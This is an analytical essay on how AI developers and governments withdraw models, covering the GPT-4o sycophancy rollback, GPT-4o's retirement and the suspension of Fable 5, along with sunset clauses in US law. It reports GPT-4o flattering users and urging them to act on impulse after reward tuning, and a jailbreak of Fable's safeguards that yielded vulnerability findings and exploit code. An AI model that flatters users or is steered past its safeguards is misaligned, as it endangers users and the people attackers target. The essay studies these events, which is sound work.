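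Defenders also have to repeat some of the work with each new model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of version 5.1, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 serious flaws. The time defenders gained in April helps against an open model as good as Mythos Preview, but much less against one as good as Mythos 5.2, so they need early access to each generation to stay ahead.

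### Large companies and everyone else

The first Glasswing partners included Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic, and companies that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM and Cisco among the companies in Daybreak. OpenAI lets approved partners build its security models into products and services they sell. A small security firm without access has to compete against companies whose tools can find flaws that its own cannot.

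Starting with large organisations made sense because a repair to Linux or a popular browser protects everyone who installs it, including people outside Glasswing. But such a repair doesn't fix flaws in booking software that a hospital wrote for itself. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners Anthropic had in June were about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

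The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is a poor argument for keeping the number of partners so low, because Glasswing partners never held the weights. Vetting still takes time, and one skilled attacker with a partner's account could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. The objection therefore seems right about the pace of widening access, but weaker about who received it first.

Access has become easier since then. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and Mythos 5.2 costs about two-thirds less per unit of text than Mythos Preview did after the free credits ran out. Smaller defenders can also buy a service from an approved company, although that makes them more dependent on the companies that had access first.

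### Whether caution depended on a lead

Stavros Gadinis told NPR that Anthropic felt ahead of its rivals when it held back Mythos. On 7 August, four months after the launch of Glasswing, OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos in November, and OpenAI had adopted a similar restriction, which suggests that the arrangement didn't depend only on Anthropic's lead. It can survive a competitor catching up if that competitor also restricts its model, but it ends if the competitor publishes its weights, because neither company can then keep the ability from attackers.

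By August, though, the restriction cost Anthropic little. More than 95% of Fable sessions had run without a switch to the weaker model, so the company could sell most of the model's capabilities while withholding the dangerous ones. The restriction had been expensive between April and June, when Anthropic kept its best model from almost all of its customers, and Gadinis's explanation fits those nine weeks best. Anthropic ended that period shortly before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared, which could have been because of the competition or simply because its safeguards were ready.

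A lead over competitors explains OpenAI's caution less well. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 when OpenAI delayed Astra in August, so OpenAI risked losing customers by waiting. But the attack on Hugging Face had just given it a separate reason to be careful. OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though by then it had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Restraint would face a harder test at a company that had fallen behind, had no recent incident and had to withhold its only competitive model.

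## Withdrawing a model that people already use

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can switch it off, which nobody can do with published weights. But people who have come to rely on the model may protest, cancel their subscriptions or be unable to do their work. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT three times within ten months, and reversed one of those withdrawals because users protested. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, which stayed offline for about 18 days.

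### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

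The fault probably came from several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward seems to have weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. In a shorter account from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

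Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard tests of behaviour, which gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied on much the same user approval that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

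Over the next two days, staff monitored how people used the update and read their feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives in every conversation, and this quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The whole episode lasted roughly five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback could not help those who had already acted on bad advice.

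The update was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the previous version, and users had been talking to it only days before. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so many people may never have known they were losing a new version.

OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. These promises covered new releases, not the withdrawal of older models, which caused OpenAI's trouble in August.

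### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. When GPT-5 reached an account, GPT-4o and several other models disappeared from it, and old conversations opened in the new model. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that users had no transition period. According to Storyboard18's *'We hear you': Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers* (2025), the change affected free and paying customers of a service with more than 700 million users.

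The next day, Sam Altman told users on Reddit that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would get GPT-4o back, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August every paying customer could choose it again without changing a setting. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg (2025), *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

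SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of critics in the thousands, a tiny share of 700 million users. Some were also reacting to a malfunction. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question broke for part of the first day, and Altman said, in a post that Willison quoted, that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". But some critics were paying customers who cancelled their subscriptions, and OpenAI could satisfy them easily because it still had the model. It restored GPT-4o only to people who paid, which suggests that the cancellations influenced its decision.

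OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, so the fact that it restored the model does not show that users can overturn a safety decision. But people missed GPT-4o's warmth, which is hard to separate from the flattery that OpenAI had rolled back in April. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model in August because it concluded that GPT-4o was harming some users, many others would have protested just as strongly.

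The final retirement went more smoothly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models offered a warmer style and more control over personality, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used.

The 0.1% figure may make the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. If it is a share of all 700 million users, it means 700,000 people a day. Free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share among those who could would have been higher. For example, if one user in twenty paid, it would have been 2%.

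OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice but never defined it, so nobody could hold him to a longer period. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave workplace customers 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Software developers kept their access through the API, and OpenAI promised to notify them before removing the model there. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as improvements shaped by users who liked GPT-4o, but it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so anyone who had settled on that model had to move again within weeks.

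### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no reason.

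The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off.

The reason, which emerged gradually, was that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave no access to the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

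Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but it also writes that the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for the government to reverse the order.

There was still a case for acting quickly. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and officials now had a report that people could get round the protections on its public version. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Few customers could have come to depend on the model three days after launch, so pausing it for checks would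 cause little disruption.

But the order fit the problem poorly, because an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one. Some observers suspected a political motive, since Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. The government has not publicly explained its choice in enough detail to show whether they were right.

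In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but asks for a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence. Lutnick's order had no published trigger, and the restriction stayed in place by default until he lifted it.

### What changed before Fable returned

The government relaxed the order in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore that model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed banned, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were still wary of giving the public any model built on this technology. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next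 day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often, especially in ordinary programming. According to Sobhan, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

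Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first. Such a scale could provide the written trigger that the order lacked, but only if the government agreed in advance what score would justify a suspension.

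Customers lost Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, but could still use the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Forbes reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). When Fable returned, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it. They got fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*).

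### The four withdrawals compared

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since release | 4 days | 15 months | 21 months | 3 days |
| Users | 500 million a week on ChatGPT | More than 700 million on ChatGPT | 0.1% of users chose it each day | Available to hundreds of millions, according to Anthropic |
| Substitute | The previous version | GPT-5, which malfunctioned on the first day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable personality | Opus 4.8, a weaker model |
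| Notice | None | None | 15 days | None |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | The US Commerce Department |
| Result | The old version returned and stayed | OpenAI restored the model to paying users within days | The model stayed retired | The government lifted its order after 18 days |

GPT-4o's age alone does not explain the results, since the model was six months older when OpenAI removed it successfully. By then, most users had switched to models they liked better. In August, users had learned about the removal on the same day they first saw its replacement.

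The number of users is also a poor measure of how many people depend on a model. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, but few would have rebuilt their work around it after three days, so user protest probably doesn't explain its return. The government changed its mind after two weeks of talks and a technical fix.

Who made the decision mattered most in Fable's case. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted government requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic could have switched Fable off but thought the evidence too weak to justify it, so the suspension happened only because someone outside the company could compel it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the suspension was a false alarm. But the same outside power would be valuable if a company refused to withdraw a dangerous model.

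### How people come to depend on a model

Someone who uses a model every day learns which instructions work and which mistakes to expect, and most of that knowledge loses its value when the developer withdraws the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users in August 2025 whose carefully built routines stopped working. According to Gizmodo, some had been comparing answers from several models to catch errors, and they could no longer do this after OpenAI moved everyone to GPT-5. Even a new model that is better on average can make a practised user worse at their job for a few weeks.

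Some people also become attached to a model. TechRound quotes one Reddit user who compared the loss of GPT-4o to "killing a friend of millions of users" and another who said it had helped them through depression and anxiety. Replacing it with a better model helps these people less, because they want the one they know. Two posts cannot show how common this attachment was, especially since people who did not mind the change had little reason to post.

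Software depends on models in a different way. A program that uses a model through an API usually requests it by its exact name and fails if that name stops working. LLM Gateway, a service that connects programs to many models, once deactivated Fable 5 over what it described as a usage-policy matter. Programs that requested Fable by name received an error, while those that let the gateway choose a model switched to another automatically.

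Testing a substitute model can take much longer than getting it running. If the hospital's queueing system lost its model, a substitute might be running within minutes, but the radiologist would have to check another 300 scans to find out whether it delayed urgent ones.

A company that has promised its customers a service built on Fable still owes them that service when Fable is offline. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that standard service agreements usually do not cover government-ordered suspensions, so the company may have to bear the loss.

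### Preparing for a withdrawal

The formula from the start gives a rough idea of what preparation is worth. A mechanism that removed 90% of bad arrangements and 10% of good ones had an expected value of 45 when undoing an arrangement cost 10. If undoing it costs 60, the value falls to

12 + 24 × 0.9 − 96 × 0.1 = 24.

Preparation that brings the cost back down to 10 is worth up to 21. The example assumes that people use the mechanism 42% of the time, which is far more often than developers withdraw models. If the chance were 5%, the same preparation would be worth only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest measures.

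Keeping the previous version ready is probably the best option, since it let OpenAI correct its April mistake in a day. The developer has to store the old version and reserve enough computing power to run it for everyone. Switching back works only if the old version does not have the same fault. Anthropic had a ready substitute for Fable because Opus 4.8 already answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked.

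Notice periods help with planned retirements. Suppose a translation agency has 60 saved instructions in ChatGPT and needs two hours to test each one on a new model. One employee working eight hours a day would need 15 working days, but OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 gave users only ten working days' notice. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a further measure that lets workplaces turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

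If a model has a dangerous fault, giving notice before withdrawing it would let the harm continue until the notice period ended. A developer could promise a fixed notice period for routine retirements and reserve immediate withdrawal for safety problems. It would then need to define what counts as a safety problem, because otherwise it could use the exception to avoid giving notice.

It also helps to be able to restrict a model without withdrawing it entirely. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the flattery before the rollback began, and Anthropic's new classifier blocked one technique and left the rest of Fable available. If Anthropic could have verified nationality, it could have kept serving Americans in June, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

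Customers can prepare too. After Fable returned, a software founder quoted in UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* advised businesses to "plan a second model into the contract". The hospital could run the monthly scan check on both models, so it would already know how well the substitute worked. But if both came from American companies, one government could restrict them at the same time, as the June limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 showed. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". An open model on the hospital's own computers would avoid that risk, but its developer could not recall it.

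## Sunset clauses: laws that lapse unless renewed

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline stayed in force until the Commerce Secretary chose to lift it. Under a sunset clause, a measure lapses unless it is renewed. Utah's AI law has such a clause, but the state has renewed it only once, so most of the evidence on how these clauses work comes from older American laws on surveillance and cybersecurity, and from reviews that many US states once used to look for agencies they no longer needed.

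### Who has to win the vote

Opponents of a permanent federal law normally need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal it. If the law has a sunset clause, they need only one of the three, because any one can refuse to renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, finds this argument in the First Congress, where Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a new import tax if it had no expiry date.

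Suppose the House, the Senate and the president decide independently, and each would keep a good law with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.4.

| | Sunset clause ends it | Opponents manage to repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Good law | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Bad law | 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% | 0.6³ ≈ 22% |

The earlier formula, 12 + 44q − 66r, gives the sunset clause an expected value of about 35 and the ordinary power of repeal about 21. The clause ends far more good laws than repeal does, but it also ends four times as many bad ones. Suppose instead that the three are quarrelling about something else, so that each would keep a good law with a probability of only 0.7. The clause then ends 66% of good laws, and its value falls to about 10, which is less than the 12 expected if nobody could end the law.

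In practice, the three do not decide independently. If one party controlled all three and they always agreed, the sunset clause and the power of repeal would end the same laws in this example, though the clause would still make someone consider whether to keep each law.

### What lawmakers learn, and what renewal costs

Gersen thinks lawmakers should prefer temporary laws in fields where they are very uncertain, especially when they respond to a new risk. They may well be wrong when they first act, and they should know more by the renewal date. The public also tends to overestimate a danger just after a frightening event, and a temporary law lets lawmakers respond without committing to it for decades.

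His third reason concerns lobbyists, who often know more than the lawmakers they talk to. An AI company that exaggerates the cost of a rule can win a permanent exemption and never have to return. If it needs the same committee's help again in three years, the committee can check its earlier claim against what happened and treat the company accordingly.

Lawmakers do not always use what they learn. Gersen gives the example of a federal tax credit for hiring certain workers, which Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. He concludes from a range of such cases that Congress neither renews every law automatically nor reconsiders every law seriously.

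A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence, because people know that it may end. A clinic that would need an expensive new system to comply with a one-year AI law might do the minimum and wait for the law to lapse. Lawmakers would then see poor results and abandon a rule that might have worked well if permanent. A temporary benefit, by contrast, looks more effective than it is because people rush to use it before it ends. Gersen therefore expects expiry dates to be most useful when the new information comes from elsewhere, such as scientific research.

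Renewing a temporary law means bargaining again, but it does not necessarily take more political effort overall than a permanent law. Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and its opponents have little reason to attack it in the second year if it will end in the third. He gives no figures, but as an illustration, a permanent law might take 100 units of political effort to pass and 10 a year to defend, while a temporary one might take 70 to pass or renew and 4 in each of the other years.

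| Form of law | Effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 |
| Five-year terms | 2 × 70 + 8 × 4 = 172 |
| Two-year terms | 5 × 70 + 5 × 4 = 370 |
| One-year terms | 10 × 70 = 700 |

The length of the term matters more here than whether the law is temporary or permanent. A very short term leaves less time to learn anything before the next vote.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is much more sceptical. She argues that faults in the legislative process deprive sunset clauses of their supposed benefits, and that the clauses also harm the process. Supporters had claimed, for example, that expiry dates make Congress face the full cost of a policy, because official estimates for a permanent law cover only a limited number of years. Kysar replies that exceptions to the budget rules and shifting baselines largely prevent this.

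Gersen expects legislatures to use temporary laws mainly for political reasons. A majority that writes an expiry date into a law decides what a later Congress must discuss. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs.

### Utah's AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire about a year later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, had to disclose when a client was dealing with generative AI. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a learning laboratory, consults businesses about possible rules and can grant AI developers temporary relief from regulation, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). It could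 therefore gather evidence before the act's expiry date.

The Future of Privacy Forum gives the original repeal date as 7 May 2025, while MLex's *Utah governor signs three AI transparency bills into law* (2025) and the National Law Review give 1 May. In March 2025 Utah postponed the repeal to 1 July 2027.

It did so through two bills. The first, S.B. 332, changed nothing except the date, as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) shows. LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) records that a legislator introduced it on 24 February and that both chambers had finished with it by 7 March, 11 days later. The second, S.B. 226, made substantial changes:

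- It narrowed the disclosure duty to "high-risk" interactions, such as those offering health or financial advice.
- It protected companies that make certain disclosures from penalties.
- It set out liability for breaking consumer protection law with AI.
- It let the state's Division of Consumer Protection write rules and enforce them.

The last three items come from the Utah Legislature's official summary (2025). Businesses that break the law face fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

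The evidence that persuaded the legislators is less clear. The official summary of S.B. 332 gives no reason for the new date, and LegiPlex describes the aim as allowing more discussion of AI's risks and benefits. Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), an unsigned guide, attributes the narrower duty to complaints from businesses that the original was too broad. Those complaints are useful information, but they come from the people who had to comply. The law was less than ten months old when the extension was introduced, so legislators could have learned little about whether disclosure helped clients.

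The expiry date may now apply to the wrong part of the law. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists Chapter 72, which contains the original act, for repeal on 1 July 2027, but does not list Chapter 75, where S.B. 226 put its new rules. If no other provision ends Chapter 75, those rules will continue by default, while the act that created the AI office will lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it. Legislators could then lose the office that could tell them how the rules are working.

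A law may have lasting effects even after it lapses. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary law as a kind of nudge. For instance, a clinic that has had to label its chatbot for two years may keep the label afterwards because patients have come to expect it.

### How temporary powers in the PATRIOT Act became permanent

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in the kind of conditions for which Gersen recommends temporary laws. It set roughly half of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005. Members then argued over the powers at length. Some backed a bill that would have limited roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and the government's power to delay telling people about a search. Others wanted to make the temporary powers permanent.

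After a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring powers permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, roving wiretaps and Section 215, which let investigators obtain business records through a secret court. It also set a new expiry date for a "lone wolf" power, added in 2004, to watch foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

Congress renewed these three powers several times. In 2015 it let them lapse for less than two days, then restored them with a ban on using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on further changes. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

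The sunset clause produced a real debate in 2005 and 2006, but 14 powers then lost their expiry dates. Four years after the attacks, opponents could no longer end those powers by blocking a renewal. They had further opportunities where the expiry date survived, and the ban on bulk collection came through one of them. A leak in 2013 helped by showing the public how the government was using Section 215, which the expiry date alone had not brought to light.

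### Section 702 and the use of a lapsed law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain overseas foreigners' messages from US companies without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also collect these foreigners' messages with Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for without a warrant. Civil liberties groups have tried for years to add a warrant requirement.

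The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that every reauthorisation has set a new sunset date and that Congress has generally amended the law at the same time.

| Congress acted | Law to expire | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created Section 702 |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Renewed it unchanged |
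| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Renewed it with limits on some FBI searches |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | Extended it briefly in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Renewed it with 56 changes, by CyberScoop's count |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Extended it for ten days |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Extended it again |

In 2024 Congress codified the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The coming renewal vote probably gave the FBI a reason to restrain itself, though supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show.

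In April 2026 a five-year renewal failed, which led to the ten-day extension (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day (Homeland Security Newswire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

Section 702 lapsed partly because of the warrant dispute and partly because of two matters that had little to do with how the programme worked. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) explains that Democrats refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte was to become acting director of national intelligence. Trump tied his support to an election bill.

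The lapse changed little at first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorisations issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire. Companies must still obey the directives they have received and remain protected from lawsuits. Lawmakers have said the surveillance court approved a one-year authorisation in March 2026, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027.

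After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so keeping them all would require more than 950 applications a day. Many would fail, because each must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. A president might therefore replace part of a lapsed power without another vote in Congress.

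*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* helps explain why nobody hurried. It argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that applies without it. For the first nine months after June, surveillance continued mostly unchanged despite the expiry, so opponents could reject a renewal without being blamed for ending the programme, and supporters could wait for a better bargain.

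Supporters saw the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January as an opportunity to renew the FISA surveillance powers. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the law then because Democratic majorities would probably write a very different version. Republican senator Mike Rounds suggested attaching it to the annual defence bill because Congress did not have two weeks to spend on surveillance alone.

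Attaching a law's renewal to a defence bill moves the burden of action back to the law's opponents. Instead of withholding their votes, they have to stop a bill that authorises more than a trillion dollars. In a letter of 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked leaders to keep Section 702 out of any bill that Congress had to pass (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

The matter was still open on 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began preparing a vote on a package of government funding and possibly the defence bill (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). The package's text was not yet public. Section 702 remained repealed, but the collection continued. The court's March order was still secret, so most people could not read the latest judicial assessment of the programme Congress was being asked to restore.

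Supporters of Section 702 also dislike the repeated bargaining. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) criticizes reformers for repackaging proposals that Congress had rejected two years earlier. Repeating the argument every two years takes a lot of time, but reformers who lose narrowly have good reason to try again when there is new evidence or a new majority, and the expiry date guarantees them the chance.

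### A cybersecurity law caught in other disputes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about hacking threats with one another and the government. If a bank finds a new attack, for example, its lawyers are less likely to object to warning other banks. Sharing is voluntary, so the law depends on companies feeling safe enough to take part.

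Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 a ten-year life, ending on 30 September 2025. The act lapsed when government funding and the temporary extension of many programmes ended, without a majority deciding that it had failed. Congress revived it, let it lapse a second time and revived it again. A funding bill that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extended it until 11 December (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026; Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

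The White House and industry wanted a long renewal. The House had passed a defence bill that included a ten-year extension, to 2035, and new provisions on AI used for cybersecurity. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders need to share warnings faster.

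Two disputes that had little to do with sharing technical warnings held up the law's renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The renewal could have bypassed him through the defence bill, but in July Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on that bill, citing military action against Iran and the bill's total cost.

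It is hard to tell how much damage the lapses did. Officials and companies warned that firms would share less, but these were predictions, and firms may have kept sharing out of habit or because they expected Congress to restore the protection. Repeated short extensions can also discourage sharing. A hospital's lawyers, for example, may refuse to approve a sharing agreement if the protection could disappear in ten weeks. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that short renewals were "counterproductive", partly for this reason.

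This case resembles the calculation in which the law is good and the deciders quarrel. Paul gained bargaining power because many people wanted the law renewed. If the law had been permanent, he would have needed a majority for his speech provision, and the sharing of warnings could have continued in the meantime.

The September funding bill also shows how renewal becomes routine. It extended many expiring programmes to the same date, including the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under a chemical safety law. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) notes that both chambers held hearings on changes to that law earlier in the year, then postponed the changes as the elections approached. Legislators who disliked the fees could vote against them only by voting against funding the government as well. The expiry date had prompted some work on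 the law, but the final vote did not depend on that work.

### What happened to state sunset reviews

In the 1970s many American states tried to make review systematic by passing laws that end an agency on a scheduled date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, wanted legislatures to examine agencies at set times and close those they no longer needed. Gersen reports that the first state passed such a law in 1976 and that half of the states eventually followed. Texas adopted its version in 1977 and still reviews agencies under it.

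Enthusiasm for sunset laws faded quickly because agencies had to prepare for the reviews, legislative committees had to conduct them, and many people saw few benefits. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Congress debated a general system of sunset reviews but never passed one.

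Calabresi's test may be too narrow. According to Gersen's summary, Lyons and Freeman's 1984 study of Tennessee found that sunset laws led legislators to review agencies more. An agency may also drop a bad rule or answer complaints faster to survive, and a count of abolished agencies would miss this. But if closer attention is the main benefit, a legislature might get much of it by reviewing agencies regularly, without threatening to close them.

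The workload helps explain why states gave up. Suppose a state reviews each of its 200 boards and agencies every ten years. It must complete 20 reviews a year, and if each takes two people six months, the reviews use 20 years of staff time annually. Most of this effort goes to bodies that nobody seriously wants to close, such as the board that licenses barbers. Workload is a weaker objection to reviewing AI laws if a state has only two or three of them.

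### Choosing what should expire, and when

An expiry date is most likely to produce a serious review when a law's supporters need votes from legislators who want specific changes. In 2006 and 2024, Congress had to bargain over surveillance powers because a large group of members would not accept a simple renewal. A serious review also needs new information. A legislature could require an independent report, six months before the expiry date, on a few measures it chose when it passed the law. For Utah, these might be how often professionals disclosed their use of AI, what disclosure cost them, and whether clients noticed.

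The term should leave enough time for that work. If a law needs a year to take full effect, a year to produce results and six months for the report, legislators should set the expiry date at least three years away. A longer term would also let businesses invest in complying. But if the term is too long, people will build their work around the rule and make it harder to change, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

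A law's sunset date should not coincide with a government funding deadline. Legislators could still put the renewal in a larger bill, as supporters of Section 702 tried to do, but they would have less excuse. A legislature could adopt a procedure that guarantees a separate vote, although a later majority could usually waive it.

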